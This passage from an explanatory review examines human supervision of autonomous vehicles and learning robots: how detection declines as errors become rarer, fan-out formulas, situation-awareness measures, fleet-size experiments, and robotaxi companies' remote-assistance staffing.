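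Training makes a policy's errors rarer, so it also makes them harder to catch. If the car attempts $E$ unwanted actions an hour and the supervisor detects a share $d$ of them, the number missed is

$$M = E(1-d).$$

The table applies this to a hypothetical car before and after training.

| | 100 errors an hour | 10 errors an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor detects 95% | 5 missed | 0.5 missed |
| Supervisor detects 60% | 40 missed | 4 missed |

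If errors fall from 100 to 10 and the supervisor stays equally alert, misses fall from 5 to 0.5. If detection drops from 95% to 60% as errors become rarer, the supervisor still misses 4. In that case, interventions fall from 95 to 6, although κ, the rate of missed interventions, hardly changes.

The drop to 60% is hypothetical, and Mishler and Chen's participants never did that badly, but their hazards came every 40 seconds on average. Even their smaller decline, from missing 1.3% of hazards to missing 6.2%, would cancel an improvement from 100 errors an hour to 21, because the supervisor would miss about 1.3 errors an hour either way.

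Researchers could separate the car's improvement from the supervisor's decline by showing the supervisor the same recorded errors at the start and end of a training session.

### When trainers stop responding

People who train an agent by rating its behaviour also respond differently as it improves. In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone developed, a person watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback while it acts. The software learns to predict that feedback and then chooses

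$$a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a),$$

where $\hat H(s,a)$ is the feedback it expects for action $a$ in situation $s$. If the agent acts quickly, the software divides each piece of feedback among several recent actions.

A trainer may praise a Tetris program for its first well-placed piece and say nothing about the fiftieth. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) calls this pattern diminishing returns and explains that TAMER can't handle it because the method assumes feedback doesn't depend on how well the agent already behaves. Fading praise could therefore teach the program that a good move has become worse. The paper adds that researchers who trained a chat program on user feedback also had trouble with dwindling feedback.

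A trainer's silence may mean satisfaction, boredom or inattention, and continued praise is also hard to interpret. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports that TAMER trainers gave more positive than negative feedback, and that this tendency grew as the robot improved. That is reasonable if the robot is performing well, but in one Tetris study, 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to a program that played terribly.

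Knox and colleagues tried to keep trainers involved by making the agent behave worse whenever the rate of feedback fell. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that trainers gave more feedback, but the agent performed worse. Deliberate errors can't be used in a car on a public road, but they are a reasonable way to test a supervisor in a simulator or a replay, where they do no harm and the software can leave them out of the training data.

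Guangliang Li and colleagues instead had the agent show trainers information about itself. In their 2013 experiment with 51 people, trainers who saw either the agent's performance or its uncertainty trained for longer and gave more feedback than those who saw neither. Only the performance display produced better agents. The researchers attribute this to people working to improve whatever number they can see, so those who saw the uncertainty tried to reduce it, which did not necessarily make the agent play better. Similarly, showing a car's supervisor a falling count of takeovers could encourage them to let errors pass, while showing them how many planted errors they had caught would encourage them to keep looking.

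## One operator supervising many vehicles or robots

After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to putting two people in each car. Companies that run robotaxis and delivery robots instead want one person to be responsible for many machines. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of research on remote operation, notes commercial proposals for one remote operator to supervise more than 30 vehicles. Researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise at once the fan-out.

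### Calculating fan-out

A robot that nobody attends to tends to do worse as time passes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define its neglect time, $NT$, as how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person then takes to get it working properly again. Each robot therefore takes up a share $IT/(NT+IT)$ of the person's time, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

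$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

If a robot works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. After helping one robot, the operator has 120 seconds to help the other six before the first needs attention again.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a closely related formula based on how long a robot stays active. *FleetScape* (2026) describes this version as the way researchers estimate how many drones one person can control.

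The operator in the example has no slack, and each robot gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that a model also has to include the time vehicles spend waiting, $WT$:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

With 20 seconds of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from 7 to 120/40 + 1 = 4. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, has not yet noticed the problem, or has not yet worked out what is happening. In simulations of uncrewed aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. The reduction was still 36% when the aircraft were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions.

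### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, so it does not show how often several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed one learning robot on four tasks and estimated the load on an operator with ten such robots. On a test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so ten robots would occupy the operator for 30.8% of the time. By that average, one person could run about 32 robots. The paper warns that these averages do not give an upper limit for simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If ten robots failed independently, about a quarter of the calls would come while the operator was already helping another robot. Vehicles on the same streets may also fail together, for example when a power cut turns off the traffic lights.

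Neglect time also depends on the operator. Someone who distrusts a robot may check it after 60 seconds when it could have worked alone for 120, which reduces the fan-out in the first example from 7 to 4. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested a model that includes the operator's estimate of the robot's abilities. The two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. Their model predicts that this overestimate grows as the operator's estimate departs further from the robot's real abilities, so poorly calibrated trust limits both the size of a fleet and its safety.

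An error that nobody notices adds nothing to interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich suggest judging a robot's current performance by measures such as how fast it approaches its goal, but they point out that a robot speeding into a dead end will look effective until it has to turn back. A larger fleet leaves less time to spot such errors, as participants in the ThriftyDAgger study found when they watched three ring-threading robots.

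One solution is to divide the work between supervisors. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve learning robots. One stays among the robots, watches them, resets them and flags those in trouble. The other monitors camera feeds through a virtual-reality headset and takes over the flagged robots. That is six robots per person, but each person does only part of the job for all twelve.

### Measuring situation awareness

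Cummings and Mitchell describe a loss of situation awareness. The standard definition of situation awareness is perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. For example, an operator with seven cars might perceive that car 4 has stopped, understand that it is waiting for a passenger, and anticipate that it will soon move off without help.

To measure situation awareness, researchers often freeze a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hide the screens and ask the operator questions. They might ask which cars have stopped, why car 4 has stopped and whether it will need help. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. It measures what the operator knew at that moment and doesn't depend on how alert they thought they were.

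Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision*, planned a NASA study that uses such questions. Participants would watch recordings of several vehicles and stay ready to act while a memory task interrupted them. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead stopped eight driving videos and asked ten people to describe aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Open descriptions can reveal what people notice unprompted, but they are harder to score than answers to fixed questions.

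Freezing the display is impossible when the vehicle is in real traffic. For public roads, Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, recommend eye tracking and observer ratings, because neither interrupts the operator.

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators instead rate their own understanding, $U$, the demand on their attention, $D$, and the attention they have available, $S$. The score is $U - (D - S)$. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people had lower SART scores and higher NASA-TLX workload when they monitored aerial vehicles than when they monitored ground vehicles. The lower SART scores came from higher demand as well as poorer understanding. Since demand is also part of workload, the two questionnaires partly measured the same thing.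 When operators rate themselves, they also cannot account for a stopped car they failed to notice.

### Watching three to nine cars

Many studies of fleet size mix the work of watching vehicles with the work of helping them. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports an experiment on watching alone, in which 24 people monitored fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated cars. When they thought a car needed help, they assigned it to a separate remote operator.

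In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each fleet size had its own 15-minute trial, with one video per car on a large screen. The cars stopped from time to time, for about 20 seconds on average. Roughly once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop that the researchers had designed to tempt people to intervene. The car might, for example, ask for help or stay still after a traffic light turned green. The display showed the car's stated reason for stopping, a timer and a coloured border that usually turned amber after ten seconds.

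Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that situation awareness was highest when people supervised five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People supervising only three cars tended to micromanage them and often requested unnecessary handovers. The average response took 13 seconds.

The paper's abstract says operators could manage temporary surges of up to nine cars without significant loss of performance, but the university's press release says performance "dropped considerably". Both could be true if average performance fell, but the change varied too much among the 24 participants to be statistically significant. Neither account is evidence that one operator could routinely supervise nine cars.

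The fan-out formula gives a much bigger fleet. If each car needs a decision every 600 seconds and each decision takes 13 seconds, one operator could supervise 600/13 + 1, or about 47 cars. But the formula leaves out the time operators spent checking the many stops that required no help.

More than half of the needless interventions (53.7%) happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and operators were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (a correlation of 0.83). Some operators said they couldn't tell whether the passengers had finished. A larger fleet may reduce such interventions because the operator has less time to worry about each car.

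People also relied heavily on the cars' messages. They intervened 92% of the time when a car requested help and held back 94% of the time when it didn't. The results therefore apply to cars that usually detect when they are stuck. When the researchers withheld the amber border for one long stop in each trial, people intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems. However, the altered stop was always the last one for that car, so experience earlier in the trial may also have affected people's response.

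The trials lasted only 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether five cars would still be the best number after hours of watching, when the vigilance decrement could matter more.

### Answering up to four cars at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) directly tested how remote operators handle simultaneous requests for help from automated cars. They had 23 people, aged 18 to 28 and new to remote control, guide one to four cars through simulated roadworks. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. They could guide only one car at a time while watching a second. Each person tried every number of cars with three ways of giving directions: choosing a path the software proposed, clicking a series of points, or drawing a route with the mouse.

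| Simultaneous requests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 20-point scales) | 5.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Lane deviation, summed over all cars and time | 168 | 355 | 566 | 686 |
| The same, divided by the number of requests | 168 | 178 | 189 | 171 |

Workload rose with every extra request, although each one raised it by less than the one before. Unresolved requests and the time cars spent waiting for instructions also increased. Performance worsened across the whole range, with no threshold below which it stayed level. With hand-drawn routes, unresolved requests rose especially sharply at four cars.

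Some of this decline would happen even if operators worked just as well with four cars as with one. If each car needed 40 seconds of attention, an operator could help only three within the 120-second limit. The total lane deviation also overstates the decline because it includes more cars, and deviation per request barely changed. Deviation averaged over the distance driven did rise, from 100 with one request to 125 with four, so operators probably guided the cars a little less accurately.

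The controls affected workload almost as much as the number of cars did. Average workload was 6.1 when people chose from proposed paths and 9.7 when they drew routes, a difference nearly as large as that between handling one request and four. A limit on cars per operator therefore makes little sense unless it also specifies what the operator has to do for each car.

Measuring only reaction time can miss the effects of being busy. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), a second task made people slower to finish helping a vehicle but not significantly slower to react to it. Researchers also cannot safely extrapolate from four vehicles to a large fleet. Aerospace America reports that NASA researchers expect an increase from four to ten aircraft to "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

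Fleet size had different effects in the two car experiments because people did different work. When they only watched, very small fleets led to unnecessary interventions, and a moderate load worked best. When they had to help several cars at once, every extra car meant more waiting.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that after two years of commercial service in Seoul, robots operated by Woowa Brothers covered 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention. Interventions per delivery had fallen to about one-eighth of the original number, and one operator could supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three. Rojas takes these figures from *The Korea Times*, and they are the company's own, not those of an independent study.

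The share of distance a robot drives without help is a poor guide to the operator's work. On a one-kilometre trip, 0.8% is eight metres, which a robot can cover in seconds, but a robot stuck against a kerb might need a minute of someone's attention without moving. If robots needed an operator 0.8% of the time, the fan-out would be 125, several times the reported number.

The other two figures allow a better check. Suppose the original operators were at their limit with three robots, so neglect time was twice the interaction time. If interventions became eight times rarer and took as long as before, the fan-out would rise to 8 × 2 + 1 = 17. Starting from two robots, it would rise to only 9. The reported figure is more than 20, so interventions may also have become shorter, the early operators may have had time to spare, or robots may now wait longer for help, which would mean worse service.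 The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Rojas does not give the number of interventions per delivery in Seoul or a breakdown of their causes. For delivery robots in general, Rojas says interventions cluster at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles. According to the headline, staff steer the Seoul robots through every crosswalk, but none of the Seoul figures support this. Rojas also reports that Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 robots in US cities, cut supervisor interventions by a third with new driving software, but does not give the original rate.

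### Robotaxis that ask for advice

In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who assist their automated vehicles. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all replied, but none fully described its staffing.

Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from cars rather than monitoring any car continuously. If a car is uncertain how to get around an obstacle, for example, it sends a request to an available agent. The agent usually answers within seconds and then waits for a request from another car. The first car keeps driving itself throughout. It can reject the advice, and in most cases it works out how to proceed before the agent answers.

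Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of agents on duty at about 70 worldwide, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, but it isn't a fan-out in the Coventry sense, because no agent watches 43 cars and some of the fleet may be parked. Staff time per trip is more informative. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of staff time a week, which is at most 106 seconds for each of the week's 400,000 trips, or about 11 seconds for each of its four million miles. The time spent giving advice must be lower, because agents also wait for requests and do other work.

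The companies give their remote staff different powers and working hours:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Reported working time |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; specialists can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | Typical nine-hour shifts |
| Tesla | Change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
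| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Twelve-hour shifts with breaks |

Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but advise a car only when it requests help. If they become too busy, the company can add staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. Treating capacity as something that changes during the day is more realistic than assuming a fixed ratio of cars to people.

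One person can serve more vehicles by giving advice on request than by watching continuously. But a car that doesn't detect its own mistake won't request help, which is also a weakness of robot-gated training. Vehicles also need a safe way to wait for a response. Aurora says its trucks can pull off the freeway if nobody responds, and Motional's cars typically stop or drive very slowly before requesting help.

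### What the companies do not publish

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Their letters also contain no workload scores or error rates for those staff. Waymo measures whether agents answer correctly and how long they take, and Motional tracks how long its staff need to connect and resolve a request, but neither company reports the results. An outside audit of Waymo's programme checked its training and practices against industry guidance. The audit is useful evidence about procedures, but not about how often agents make mistakes.

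Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, and attributes the drop to better lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages can't show how much the work has decreased. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance.

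Incorrect advice from a remote agent led to at least one known error. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on the advice and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car followed the advice even though the companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. A count of missed requests would not include this error, because the car asked for help and a person answered.

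Such errors could also affect later trips. Motional says path plans reviewed by its remote staff can become training data for its driving system. If a wrong answer goes unnoticed, the software could learn from it as if it were a correction.
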